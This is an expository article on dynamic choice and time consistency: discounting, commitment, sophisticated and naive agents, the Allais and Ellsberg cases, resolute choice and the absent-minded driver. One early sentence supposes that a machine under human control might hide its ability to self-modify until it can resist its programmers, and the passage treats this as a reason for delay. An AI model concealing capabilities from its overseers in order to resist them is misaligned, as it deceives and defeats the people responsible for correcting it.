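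The agent may also find it easier to bind its later self. One drastic method is to make that self less intelligent or less informed, so that it trusts the plan of its more capable predecessor. This fails if the later self faces too many situations for the plan to cover, and a weakened self may blunder.

Two of their reasons support delaying the change. A machine under human control might hide its ability to modify itself until it is strong enough to resist its programmers. A machine racing to gather resources in an expanding universe might not want to take even a few nanoseconds to make the change. Waiting has a drawback that they do not discuss. An agent that puts off the change until Tuesday will anchor its weights to Tuesday and take the 16. A delay of nanoseconds hardly matters, but a machine that hides for years leaves the choice of anchor to a later self with quite different priorities.

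Their last reason is that the anchored agent has to know how much time has passed, but according to relativity, clocks run at different rates at high speed or near a black hole. A later self that is only partly bound to the plan could travel fast to change its count of elapsed time. Two copies of the agent could also disagree if one made a fast journey and returned.

Of the six, only a dislike of being changed gives the agent a reason to think the change would make things worse. The others concern whether the agent can make the change, what it would have to give up to do so, and when to do it.

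### Which discounting is consistent

The anchored agent discounts hyperbolically and is still time-consistent, so exponential discounting cannot be the only consistent kind. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, found the exact condition. They let the agent use a different set of weights at each date. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the self at date k gives to a payoff at date t. An agent that maximises the weighted sum of its expected payoffs is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each date k, there is a positive number α_k such that

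```
d(k, t) = α_k × d(1, t)     for every date t from k onwards
```

Each later self must use the first self's weights for the remaining dates, multiplied by some positive constant. This is sufficient because such scaling does not change which policy is best.

It is necessary because two selves who disagree about the relative weight of two dates will disagree about some pair of payoffs on those dates. On Monday, the hyperbolic agent gives Wednesday 2/3 of Tuesday's weight, so it would accept as little as 20 on Tuesday in place of 30 on Wednesday. On Tuesday, it gives Wednesday only 1/2 of Tuesday's weight, so it would accept as little as 15. Any Tuesday payment between 15 and 20, such as the 16 in the example, therefore produces a reversal.

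If the weights depend only on delay, only exponential discounting satisfies the condition. Strotz proved this in continuous time, and people often repeat the result without mentioning that the weights must depend only on delay. *Markov decision processes with time-varying geometric discounting*, for example, describes exponential discounting with a constant factor as the only time-consistent discount function. If the weights can also depend on the calendar date or the agent's age, any set of weights for the first date satisfies the condition, provided that later selves keep using it.

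An agent that gives equal weight to every payoff before a fixed date and none to later ones is consistent. An agent that gives date t the weight 1/t², counting from its birth, is also consistent, although it becomes more patient as it ages. At date 1 it gives the next date 25% of the current date's weight, and at date 9 it gives the next date 81%. This causes no conflict, because its first self already gave dates 9 and 10 those relative weights.

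Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent whose horizon moves with it, so that it always cares only about the current step and the next one. It can collect 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on, but it can collect only once. At every step it prefers to wait one more for the larger reward, so it never collects anything. An agent that discounts exponentially with δ = 0.9 would wait two steps and take the 3/4.

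Inconsistent preferences need not lead to such bad behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter point out that game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead, and that this seldom makes them play worse, presumably because few games reward endless delay.

### Consistency, stationarity and time invariance

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse.

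- **Stationarity** concerns a single day's preferences. If the agent prefers 100 now to 105 in a week, it also prefers 100 in four weeks to 105 in five.
- **Time invariance** compares the same delays on different days. If the agent prefers 100 now to 105 in a week, then in four weeks it will still prefer 100 at once to 105 a week later.
- **Time consistency** compares the same calendar dates on different days. If the agent now prefers 105 in week five to 100 in week four, it will still prefer it when week four arrives.

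Any two of these properties imply the third. Suppose, for example, that an agent is time-invariant and time-consistent, and that it prefers 100 now to 105 in a week. Because it is time-invariant, in week four it will prefer 100 immediately to 105 in week five. Because it is time-consistent, today it also prefers 100 in week four to 105 in week five. Its preferences are therefore stationary. An agent can thus have just one of the properties, but not exactly two.

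| Weight on a future payoff | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ^t, for delay t | yes | yes | yes |
| 1/(1 + t), for delay t | no | yes | no |
| 1/(1 + t + m), anchored to Monday | no | no | yes |
| δ^t, with a different δ on each day | yes | no | no |

In many experiments, people choose on one day between payments now and payments later, and a reversal in their answers is treated as time inconsistency. This inference is valid only if preferences are time-invariant. The anchored agent would reverse its answers but still carry out its plans. The agent in the last row would later change its mind, even though its answers on any one day would show no reversal. Halevy's experiments questioned students again weeks later, and about half of those who chose inconsistently had stationary preferences.

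The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that time invariance is as harmless an assumption as it looks. His *Time consistency and stationarity* describes someone who likes wine now and then but not two days running. She had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so she wants a glass today. She knows she will drink wine in nine days, so she does not want any in ten. Her preferences are not stationary, but she agrees with her later self about day ten. Schwarz objects that Halevy's definitions assume that a payoff's value does not depend on what comes before or after it, although Halevy writes that he makes no such assumption.

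The definitions in Millner and Heal (2018), *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, fit this case better because they apply to preferences over whole streams of future consumption and let those preferences depend on the past. By these definitions, the wine drinker is consistent but not time-invariant, and any two of the three properties still imply the third. But her tastes, in the ordinary sense, have not changed, so a failure of time invariance may show only that she has a different past.

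Millner and Heal use the distinction to explain how a group of consistent people can be inconsistent. In an invented example, a couple share their savings and discount exponentially, one with δ = 0.9 and the other with δ = 0.5. If they always average their weights equally, a payoff counts for 1 now, 0.70 next year, and 0.53 the year after. Today they give a payoff in two years 76% of the weight of a payoff in one year, but a year from now they will give the later payoff only 70% of the weight of the earlier one.

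To be consistent, the couple must shift influence towards the patient partner each year, in proportion to each partner's discount factor. After one year the patient partner has 64% of the influence and the other has 36%, and eventually the patient partner has nearly all of it. This still gives both partners equal weight for ever if their welfare is measured over their whole lives from the day they began. The couple must give up either time invariance or time consistency, since their preferences are not stationary.

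### Planning around one's later selves

A sophisticated agent that can neither bind nor rewrite its later selves has to predict what they will do. Economists model this as a game in which the self at each date is a separate player who chooses only that date's action. An equilibrium is a policy that no self wants to depart from at its own date, given what the others will do. This must hold after every possible history, including those the policy never reaches.

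Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with an agent that first decides whether to stop or go on.

```
FIRST DATE        SECOND DATE                PAYOFFS AT DATES 1, 2, 3

stop  -------------------------------------  4, 0, 0

go on  ---------  take 3 now  -------------  1, 3, 0
            \
             ---  take 1 now, 3 later  ----  1, 1, 3
```

The first self gives the three dates weights of 2, 1 and 2. Its favourite plan is to go on and then wait for the later 3, which it values at 2 + 1 + 6 = 9. But the second self gives dates 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1. It values taking 3 now at 9 and waiting at only 6, so it takes the 3. The naive agent goes on and gets an outcome its first self values at 5. The sophisticated agent foresees this and stops at once, which its first self values at 8. If it could bind its second self, it would get 9, so binding is worth 1 to it.

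The agent would also gain if the tempting payoff were smaller. If taking the money at the second date brought only 1, the second self would value that at 3 and prefer to wait, so the first self could get its 9. A time-consistent agent could never benefit from having an option made worse in this way. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, use a similar pair of cases to show that the sophisticated agent is not just a consistent agent with different weights. It prefers stopping to the patient outcome in one case and the reverse in the other, and no single set of weights would produce both preferences.

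Lattimore and Hutter also prove that every environment their model covers has at least one equilibrium. There may be several, and the selves may disagree about which is best. In the problem of the growing reward, the agent that looks only two steps ahead has two equilibria. In one, the selves at odd steps would collect and those at even steps would wait, so the agent takes 1/2 immediately. In the other, the selves at odd steps would wait and those at even steps would collect, so the agent waits one step and takes 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can select the better equilibrium by waiting.

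But the second self can reason in the same way. It would rather be in the equilibrium where the third self collects 3/4, so it waits too, and the agent again procrastinates forever. Choosing an equilibrium helps only if later selves keep to it, which itself requires commitment. A known last step would remove this problem, because the final self would collect, the one before it would wait, the one before that would collect, and so on back to the present.

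A sophisticated agent, who foresees their own inconsistency, can save more or less than a naive agent, who does not. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, compare two such agents with the same wealth and discount weights, who spend that wealth over a finite life. The parameter θ measures how strongly the agents resist uneven consumption over time. Whatever the discount weights are, the sophisticated agent saves a larger share than the naive one if θ is above 1, a smaller share if θ is below 1, and the same share if θ equals 1.

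The sophisticated agent knows that its later selves will spend its savings in ways it would not choose, so it expects less value from saving than the naive agent does. This makes saving less attractive, but it also means the agent must save more to provide adequately for later dates. When θ is above 1, the second effect is stronger, and the sophisticated agent saves more than the naive one. Groneck and colleagues find that this result no longer holds when the agent has uncertain wages or cannot borrow.

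### Agents that are almost consistent

Real calculations involve rounding and limited foresight, so even an agent meant to discount exponentially may be slightly inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter put a limit on the damage. They define the loss as the difference, by the first self's weights, between its favourite policy and what happens if each self naively follows its own favourite. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the later version of their theorem gives

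```
loss ≤ ε + Δ(1, 2) + Δ(2, 3) + ... + Δ(t−1, t)
```

Here Δ(k, k + 1) is the total difference between the weights that two successive selves give to the dates still to come, and t is the date after which the agent can expect at most ε of further value, whatever it does. The 2011 version had an extra term for the difference between the first self's weights and those of the self at date t.

The bound is useful only if the weights are first put on a common scale. An exponential agent that resets the current date's weight to 1 every day appears to change its weights constantly, even though its preferences never change. In the Monday example, the weights used on Tuesday are 1 for Tuesday and 1/2 for Wednesday. Halving them gives 1/2 and 1/4, which match Monday's weight for Tuesday and differ from its weight for Wednesday by 1/12. With payoffs of up to 30 and none after Wednesday, the loss can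 be at most 30/12 = 2.5. The actual loss is 2, and it would approach 2.5 if the Tuesday payment were just above 15.

Lattimore and Hutter apply the theorem to an agent that discounts consistently but can plan only N steps ahead. Its loss is at most the sum of the first self's weights on dates from about N to 2N. With δ = 0.9 and payoffs between 0 and 1, this bound is about 1 out of a possible 7.9 for N = 20, and about 0.05 out of a possible 9 for N = 50. Small differences between successive selves can still add up. In another of their examples, each self passes up a good reward for a slightly better one at the next step, and the first self loses almost as much as the bound allows.

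## Agents that break expected utility: the Allais tree and the Ellsberg urn

An agent that does not discount the future and whose tastes never change can still abandon its plans if it ranks gambles in a way that violates expected utility theory, as many people do. The economist Maurice Allais published the first examples in 1953. In a later version, people typically prefer 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

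No utility function fits both preferences. Let u(0) = 0. The first preference requires u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000), so an agent that maximises expected utility would also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000.

### A plan to gamble

The second pair of gambles is the same as the first, except that every chance of winning is a quarter as large. A single tree can therefore contain both pairs if a 75% chance of winning nothing comes before the choice.

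```
FIRST DRAW        CHOICE                           OUTCOME

75%  --------------------------------------------  nothing

25%  -----------  take the money  ---------------  3,000
            \
             ---  gamble  ----------  80%  ------  4,000
                              \
                               -----  20%  ------  nothing
```

Before the first draw, planning to gamble gives the agent a 20% chance of 4,000, since 25% of 80% is 20%. Planning to take the sure 3,000 gives it a 25% chance of 3,000. It prefers the 20% chance of 4,000, so it plans to gamble. If it survives the draw, it must choose between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and it takes the 3,000.

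To quantify this reversal, suppose the agent dislikes disappointment. It values a gamble at the amount V for which the average gain above V equals twice the average shortfall below V. For the 80% chance of 4,000, 0.8 × (4,000 − V) = 2 × 0.2 × V, so V is 2,667. The same rule values the 20% chance of 4,000 at 444 and the 25% chance of 3,000 at 429.

The agent uses this rule before and after the draw, so its ranking of any two gambles never changes, whereas Ulysses ranks going home and staying differently once he hears the song. The Allais agent changes its mind because, once it survives the draw, it no longer counts the 75% chance of getting nothing.

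A sophisticated agent foresees that it will take the money, so the tree is worth 429 to it. The tree would be worth 444 if the agent could bind itself to gamble, so it would pay up to 15.9 (the difference before rounding) to do so. It would pay the same amount not to learn the result of the draw until it had chosen. News that arrives before a choice can harm this agent, because its later self will use the news in a way its present self does not want.

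A naive agent expects to gamble anyway, so it pays nothing to bind itself, but someone could exploit it. Suppose it holds a ticket that pays 3,000 if it survives the draw. Before the draw, it would pay up to 16 to swap the 3,000 for the gamble. After surviving, it would pay up to 333 to swap back, leaving it with the original prize minus both fees.

The proof that binding has no value assumes that making one branch of a gamble worse never makes the whole gamble better. This agent violates that assumption. After the draw, it considers the gamble worse than the 3,000, but before the draw it thinks replacing the 3,000 with the gamble improves the tree.

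He and Zhou trace some time inconsistency to probability weighting, in which an agent overweights or underweights probabilities when making decisions. They also cite work by Nicholas Barberis in which a naive agent accepts a series of unfavourable casino bets and leaves when it is ahead.

### Three conditions that force expected utility

The Allais agent's trouble is an instance of a general conflict. Peter Hammond showed in the 1980s that an agent must maximise expected utility if, in every tree it might face, it is time-consistent, accepts reduction (only a gamble's final probabilities matter to it), and is a consequentialist in decision trees (it chooses at each point only by what can still happen).

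*Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) presents the argument with two trees. In one, the agent chooses between lotteries P and Q. In the other, it receives a third lottery R with probability 1 − α, and otherwise reaches a choice between P and Q.

1. Suppose the agent prefers P to Q in the simple tree.
2. If it reaches the choice in the larger tree, what can still happen is the same as in the simple tree. By consequentialism, it prefers P there too.
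3. Suppose that at the start of the larger tree it nevertheless ranked the plan to choose Q at least as high as the plan to choose P. By time consistency, it would still rank Q at least as high when it reached the choice, which contradicts step 2. So it prefers the plan to choose P.
4. By reduction, the two plans are the one-stage lotteries αP + (1 − α)R and αQ + (1 − α)R. So the agent prefers the first of these mixtures to the second.

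This is the independence axiom, which appeared as "substitution" in the axioms for temporal lotteries. An agent that satisfies it and has a complete, transitive and continuous ranking must maximise expected utility. In the Allais tree, P is the sure 3,000, Q is the 80% chance of 4,000, R is a payoff of zero and α is 0.25.

Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory*, studied the problem for gambles whose stages take no time to play out, so the conflict does not depend on waiting. The range of trees the agent might face does matter. Hammond's later version of the argument, in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), likewise covers an unrestricted domain of finite trees, but an agent that will only ever face certain trees has more freedom.

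### Which condition to give up

An agent with Allais preferences must break one of the three conditions, but only some of these violations give it a reason to bind itself.

An agent that gives up reduction works backwards through the tree. It first replaces the gamble after the draw with its value, 2,667, and then applies its rule again to the draw. The plan to take the money is worth 429 and the plan to gamble is worth 381, so the agent plans to take the money. It later does so, and therefore has no reason to bind itself. But it values a single draw with a 20% chance of 4,000 at 444, and would pay up to 16 to replace the tree with that draw. Like the Kreps–Porteus agent that pays for early news, it would pay to change the time at which a risk resolves.

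Kreps–Porteus agents keep the substitution axiom for risks that resolve at the same date, so they cannot have Allais preferences over such risks. *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution* (Chew and Epstein, 1989) shows that an agent must maximize expected utility if it is time-consistent, ignores what might have happened, and is completely indifferent to when risks resolve. An agent that cares about when risks resolve can be time-consistent and still have Allais preferences.

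Chew and Epstein think an agent that cares when it learns an outcome can be perfectly rational. In their example, a doctoral student about to spend a month in France can learn her exam result before or after the trip. She may reasonably prefer either. If she is instead waiting to hear which of two equally attractive universities has offered her a job, she is more likely not to care when she finds out. They show that an agent indifferent to timing only in cases like the job offer need not maximise expected utility.

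The economist Mark Machina defends giving up consequentialism in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). After surviving the 75% chance of nothing, his agent still takes that risk into account when it chooses. It compares a 20% chance of 4,000 with a 25% chance of 3,000, so it gambles as planned. In a passage that Gul and Lantto quote, Machina describes such a risk as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but not irrelevant.

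Machina's best-known example is a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child. When her daughter wins the toss, her son points out that she still prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, so she should toss again. She refuses, because he has already had his chance. Her refusal seems reasonable, even though she takes into account a branch that did not occur. Gul and Lantto reply that cases like this depend on fairness in dividing an indivisible prize, so we may learn little from them about rational choice under risk.

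Machina's agent also has to remember the earlier draw. Without that draw, it would choose the 3,000 over the gamble, so if it forgot the draw, it would take the 3,000 in the tree as well. It must also decide how far back its history goes, because anyone who reaches a choice has already come through many other risks, and counting more of them could change what it chooses.

Gul and Lantto propose a weaker form of consequentialism that limits how much past risks can matter. Suppose the best lottery available at the start is still available later, and no new lotteries have become available. The agent then has no reason for disappointment or elation, so it must still be willing to choose that lottery. This condition allows Machina's agent to gamble in the Allais tree, because the sure 3,000 was not available before the draw.

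They prove that an agent that is consistent, has continuous preferences and always favours better odds satisfies this condition exactly when its preferences have a property called betweenness. Betweenness means that an agent indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. The disappointment-averse agent's preferences have this property. Betweenness also lets an agent work out its choice on each branch separately. Suppose someone's two best plans for getting to work are to drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, and to take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Then driving if it rains and walking if it is sunny must be just as good.

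| Agent | Condition it gives up | What it does after the draw | Value of the tree before the draw | What it would pay to bind itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | reduction | takes the money | 429 | nothing |
| Machina's | consequentialism | gambles | 444 | nothing |
| Sophisticated | time consistency | takes the money | 429 | up to 16 |

### Keeping the plan without ropes

A resolute agent would also gamble and value the tree at 444. After the draw, Machina's agent prefers to gamble, whereas a resolute agent may prefer the 3,000 but gamble anyway because that was its plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice as a way to get the benefits of binding oneself without paying for it.

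As in the case of Ulysses, critics object that such an agent acts against its present preference. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls the idea behind this objection the standard view, which holds that whether an action is rational depends on how well it serves the agent's preferences at the time.

David Gauthier replied with a story from Hume about two farmers who would both gain by helping each other with the harvest. Farmer A's field ripens first. Once B has helped him, A would do better not to return the favour. B foresees this and does not help, so both harvest alone. A would do better if he were the kind of person who keeps his assurances, because B could then trust him. Gauthier concluded that we should judge ways of deciding, rather than single actions, by how well they serve an agent's preferences. Under his rule, A should keep an assurance if doing so leaves him better off than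 if he had never given it.

Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, argues that this reasoning fails when preferences change. Her example is someone who wants to watch one episode of a TV show during a coffee break but knows that she will then want to watch another. If she is sophisticated, she watches none, although she prefers one episode to none throughout. Under Gauthier's rule, she should resolve to watch one and then stop. But her preferences change, unlike the farmers'. After the first episode, the way of deciding that best serves her preferences lets her watch the second.

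Gauthier later pointed out that, even while tempted, she may want to resist similar temptations in future. Thoma answers that she would then most prefer a policy of resisting every such temptation except today's.

McClennen's argument treats the viewer's successive selves as partners. They all prefer one episode to none, so they all gain if the later self cooperates. Thoma finds this unconvincing, however closely the selves are related. If they are separate agents, the later one never agreed to the bargain. She is like a farmer who returns from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest of his field without being asked. If they are one agent, she has changed her mind, and nobody is obliged to help a partner who no longer wants the help.

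Bratman objects that the earlier self no longer exists when the later one is supposed to cooperate. Thoma does not find this decisive, since Gauthier's rule can also require people to keep their word to the dead. Bratman's own test is whether, once the plan is over, the agent will regret having given in. The philosopher Richard Holton argues that it can be rational not to reconsider a resolution, even if reconsidering would change one's mind.

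These defences give different results in the Allais tree. Bratman's test does not favour gambling, because an agent that takes the 3,000 has nothing to regret. The arguments of Gauthier and McClennen depend on what the agent would have done without a resolution, and the case for being resolute is strongest when it would have paid to bind itself. If it could have bound itself for 10, it would have done so, and its later self would now face the gamble with 10 less. Keeping the plan without being bound therefore leaves both selves 10 better off. If the agent had no way to bind itself, it would have reached the same choice and taken the 3,000, so keeping the resolution makes its later self worse off by that self's own ranking.

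Thoma suggests that we stop treating preferences as the final standard of rational action. A tempted person's preferences may misrepresent what she cares about. If her deeper concerns favour watching one episode throughout, it is rational for her to stop after one, and no special theory of resolution is needed. Thoma sees a possible role for resolution when those concerns permit more than one ranking of the options. Keeping to one permitted ranking could then save the agent from an outcome that is worse on all of them. The Allais agent may be in this position, since wanting more money does not by itself determine how much risk to take for it. Paying for ropes and then gambling is worse, on any ranking, than gambling without them.

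### The Ellsberg urn

An agent can have the same trouble when it does not know the odds. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses a version of an example by Daniel Ellsberg. People bet on the color of one ball drawn from an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. They typically choose the bet whose odds they know, so they prefer a bet on black to a bet on red. But if both bets also pay on yellow, they prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" for the same reason.

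A maxmin agent, which judges each bet by the least favourable probabilities it thinks possible, has the same preferences. Suppose a winning bet pays 120 and the agent thinks the urn contains between 30 and 50 red balls. Each bet is then worth the smallest number of balls that might win, so black is worth 40 and red only 30. "Red or yellow" is worth 80, but "black or yellow" is worth only 70, because there may be as few as 30 yellow balls.

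Now suppose the agent learns whether the ball is yellow before it chooses between black and red, and yellow pays 120 whatever it chooses. Before it learns this, the agent plans to bet on red if the ball is not yellow, because that plan is worth 80 and planning to bet on black is worth 70.

When the agent hears "not yellow", it updates each of its possible probabilities by Bayes' rule. If the urn contains r red balls, the chance of black is now 40/(40 + r), which lies between 4/9 and 4/7, and the chance of red lies between 3/7 and 5/9. At worst, a bet on black is worth 4/9 of 120, or 53.3, and a bet on red is worth 3/7 of 120, or 51.4, so the agent bets on black, contrary to its plan.

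The plan looked safe because yellow protected the agent against a shortage of red balls, since an urn with fewer red balls has more yellow ones. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it loses this protection. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will then bet on black, so it would pay up to 10 beforehand to bind itself to red.

As in the Allais tree, the reversal reflects a general conflict. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it faces the same choice whether or not yellow would have paid. If it works backwards and ignores what did not happen, it must bet on the same colour in both cases, so it cannot plan to follow Ellsberg's pattern and then carry out the plan. Hill (2020) disputes the usual account, arguing that economists have formalised dynamic consistency incorrectly and that a better definition removes the conflict.

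Like Machina, Hanany and Klibanoff keep time consistency by giving up consequentialism. When their agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it updates only the probabilities that support its plan. If yellow would have paid nothing, it can keep the possibilities with 30 to 40 red balls and bet on black. If yellow would have paid, it can keep those with 40 to 50 red balls and bet on red.

This agent gains nothing by binding itself, but its beliefs after the news depend on the bets it was offered and the plan it made. In this example, it could avoid that dependence by keeping only the possibility of exactly 40 red balls, which would make it indifferent between betting on black and betting on red. But if it could also take a fixed payment of 63.3 whenever the ball was not yellow, no single set of beliefs would support both plans.

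### A larger set of possibilities

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, keep both time consistency and consequentialism by restricting the set of probability distributions from which the agent starts. They require the set to be rectangular, which means that if you combine one member's probabilities for the next piece of news with any members' probabilities after each possible piece of news, the resulting distribution is also in the set.

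The original set for the urn is not rectangular. The chance of "not yellow" ranges from 7/12 to 3/4, and the chance of black given "not yellow" ranges from 4/9 to 4/7, but each value of the first allows only one value of the second. If "not yellow" has probability 3/4, for instance, the urn must contain 50 red balls, so the chance of black given "not yellow" must be 4/9. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original allows every combination of values from the two ranges.

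| Bet, with a prize of 120 | Original set, before the news | Rectangular set, before the news | Either set, after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40 | 31.1 | 53.3 |
| Red | 30 | 30 | 51.4 |
| Black or yellow | 70 | 70 | 53.3 |
| Red or yellow | 80 | 68.6 | 51.4 |

With the rectangular set, the agent prefers black to red in both pairs, before and after the news. It has no reason to bind itself, but it no longer has Ellsberg's preferences. It also treats known odds as unknown. The agent knows that the chance of black is one in three, but the set now allows anything from 26% to 43%. So the agent values the bet on "red or yellow" as if only 68.6 balls won, although it knows that exactly 80 do.

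Epstein and Schneider accept this drawback, and conclude from the urn that consistency can be "problematic" for agents that dislike unknown odds. In their view, the larger set of probabilities reflects both the agent's beliefs and how it reasons backwards from later choices, so the agent doesn't have to believe that every probability in the set could be the true one.

They find the condition much more natural when an agent forms its beliefs one step at a time. In one of their examples, a quantity goes up or down by 1 at each date. If the agent knows only that the chance of a rise lies within some range, and the range is the same at every step whatever has happened before, its set of probabilities is automatically rectangular.

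Hayashi's *Intertemporal Substitution, Risk Aversion and Ambiguity Aversion* (2003) combines this model with Kreps–Porteus utility and shows that it too depends on a concern with timing. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent bets on red or on yellow. If the coin lands after the draw, each of the 80 red and yellow balls gives an even chance of winning, so the bet is worth 40. If the coin lands first, the agent has a bet on red alone or yellow alone, each worth only 30. Hayashi proves that an agent in his model that is always indifferent between the two orders must maximise expected utility.

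Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which news arrives. If nobody announces whether the ball is yellow, the original set causes no reversal, and "red or yellow" is worth 80 again. An agent that adjusts its set for each tree would therefore pay up to 10 to prevent the announcement. If the first news were whether the ball is black, the original set would be rectangular and the larger one would not. Epstein and Schneider's agent can violate expected utility and still be time-consistent because its set has to be rectangular for only one order of news, whereas Hammond's theorem requires consistency in every tree.

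## An agent that forgets: the absent-minded driver

The proof that binding has no value assumed that the agent's memory is intact. An agent has imperfect recall if it forgets something it once knew. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes such an agent, which seems to change its mind about its plan even though it maximises expected utility and nothing unexpected happens. Battigalli (1997) contrasts this case with Strotz's because the forgetful agent's preferences over outcomes never change.

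### Two exits that look alike

A man in a bar is planning his drive home. He has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first leads to a dangerous area, and if he misses both he will spend the night at a motel.

```
FIRST EXIT          SECOND EXIT          PAYOFF

leave  --------------------------------  0  (dangerous area)

continue  --------  leave  ------------  4  (home)
             \
              ----  continue  ---------  1  (motel)
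```

He is absent-minded and knows it. When he comes to an exit he cannot tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one, so he cannot plan to do different things at the two exits. Always leaving brings 0 and always continuing brings 1. Tossing a coin at each exit is better, with an average of 1.25. If he continues with probability p each time, the trip is worth

```
4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p²  =  4p − 3p²
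```

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose he is at an exit. Under his plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two trips out of three. Over many trips, three out of every five exits he sees are first exits, so he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first. He then works out which single probability q would be best for this exit and any later one:

```
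3/5 × (4q − 3q²)  +  2/5 × (q + 4(1 − q))
```

The answer is q = 1/3, which has an expected payoff of 1.8, while his original plan now has an expected payoff of 1.6. He seems to want to exit twice as often as he planned. Yet he always knew he would reach an exit, so seeing one gives him no new information in the ordinary sense.

If he continued with probability 1/3 at every exit, his expected payoff, calculated at the bar, would be only 1. He would not settle on 1/3 either, because using it would raise his probability of being at the first exit to 3/4, and with that belief his best probability of continuing is 1/2. The only probability he would keep after recalculating is 4/9. Its expected payoff at the bar is about 1.19, so a driver who expects to reason this way would sacrifice up to about 0.15 of expected payoff to have someone hold him to 2/3.

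### Choosing only for the exit in front of him

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replied that there is no paradox or inconsistency. In their view, the driver can choose only what to do at his current exit. He should take his behaviour at the other exit as fixed, and he expects it to follow the plan.

```
leave:     3/5 × 0                    +  2/5 × 4  =  1.6
continue:  3/5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4)  +  2/5 × 1  =  1.6
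```

Leaving and continuing are worth the same, and so is any mixture of them. He has no reason to depart from 2/3.

The tie does not depend on these particular numbers. Viewed from the bar, a small rise in p changes the value of the trip by its effect at the first exit plus its effect at the second, weighted by the chance of reaching the second. At the best p these effects cancel. The driver's belief at an exit gives the two effects the same relative weights, so they also cancel when he reconsiders there. Piccione and Rubinstein had considered this approach themselves, treating each visit to an exit as a separate self, and proved that the best plan passes this test in any finite decision problem with imperfect recall.

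His valuation of the trip still rises from 4/3 to 1.6 when he reaches an exit. In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry show that such a shift need not cause a conflict. A car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits, and a passenger who cannot tell them apart can buy a $30 ticket at each one. A ticket pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start the chance is 1/4, so a single ticket loses money on average. At an exit the passenger puts the chance at 1/3 and buys. This policy gains $5 on average, because the passenger always holds two tickets when the car passes both exits. So the passenger at the start, who would refuse a single ticket, still wants the later self to buy one at each exit.

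Some bad plans also pass the test. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which a person forgets their own first move. Suppose someone puts a key in the left or right drawer and later has to look for it without remembering which they used. Finding it on the left is worth 1, finding it on the right is worth 2, and looking in the wrong drawer is worth nothing. "Left both times" passes, because changing only one of the two choices means looking in the wrong drawer. This person needs to make a good plan at the start and remember it, but nobody has to make them follow it.

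### What remains disputed

The reply works only if the driver can randomise. Suppose he can't, and plans to continue at both exits, which is worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so leaving is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. He wants to leave, even though he is choosing only for the exit in front of him. But if he expects to leave at any exit he sees, he must be at the first one, and he would do better to continue now and leave at the next. Whichever he expects to do, he prefers the other. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, think the paradox is strongest here, and see no reason why a rational agent must have a random device. If this driver would end up leaving at the first exit, which is worth 0, then binding himself at the bar to continue is worth 1 to him.

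The reply also depends on the driver believing that he is at the first exit with probability 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein find another rule reasonable, in which he takes the probability of each complete trip and divides it equally among the exits he reaches on that trip. A third of his trips end at the first exit and the rest reach both exits, so he is at the first with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and leaving is worth 4/3, so he wants to abandon the plan after all.

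The main disagreement is over what the driver controls. Aumann and colleagues wrote that only wizardry could let the driver at one exit choose for the other. Piccione and Rubinstein found it just as mysterious to assume that he treats his present change of mind as no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances. They think both assumptions have some appeal and neither is always right. But the calculation that gave 1/3 has a separate fault, because it changes his behaviour at both exits while keeping a belief that depends on the old behaviour. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves observe that a state in standard decision theory should be independent of the agent's actions, whereas "being at the second intersection" depends on what he did at the first.

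In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa (1997) would rule out such trees. He models the driver as two agents, either of whom may reach the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein object that in his game one agent could always leave while the other always continued, for an average payoff of 2, which no plan can give the real driver.

They also describe a driver who can modify himself. A program picks his action at each exit, and he then types Y to accept it or N to replace the program for the rest of the trip. Suppose the program continues with probability 2/3 and the replacement with probability 1/3. If he thinks he would have typed Y at any earlier exit, N is worth 1.8 to him and Y is worth 1.6. This time he does control the later exit, so he seems to have a reason to replace a program that was the best choice when he was at the bar.

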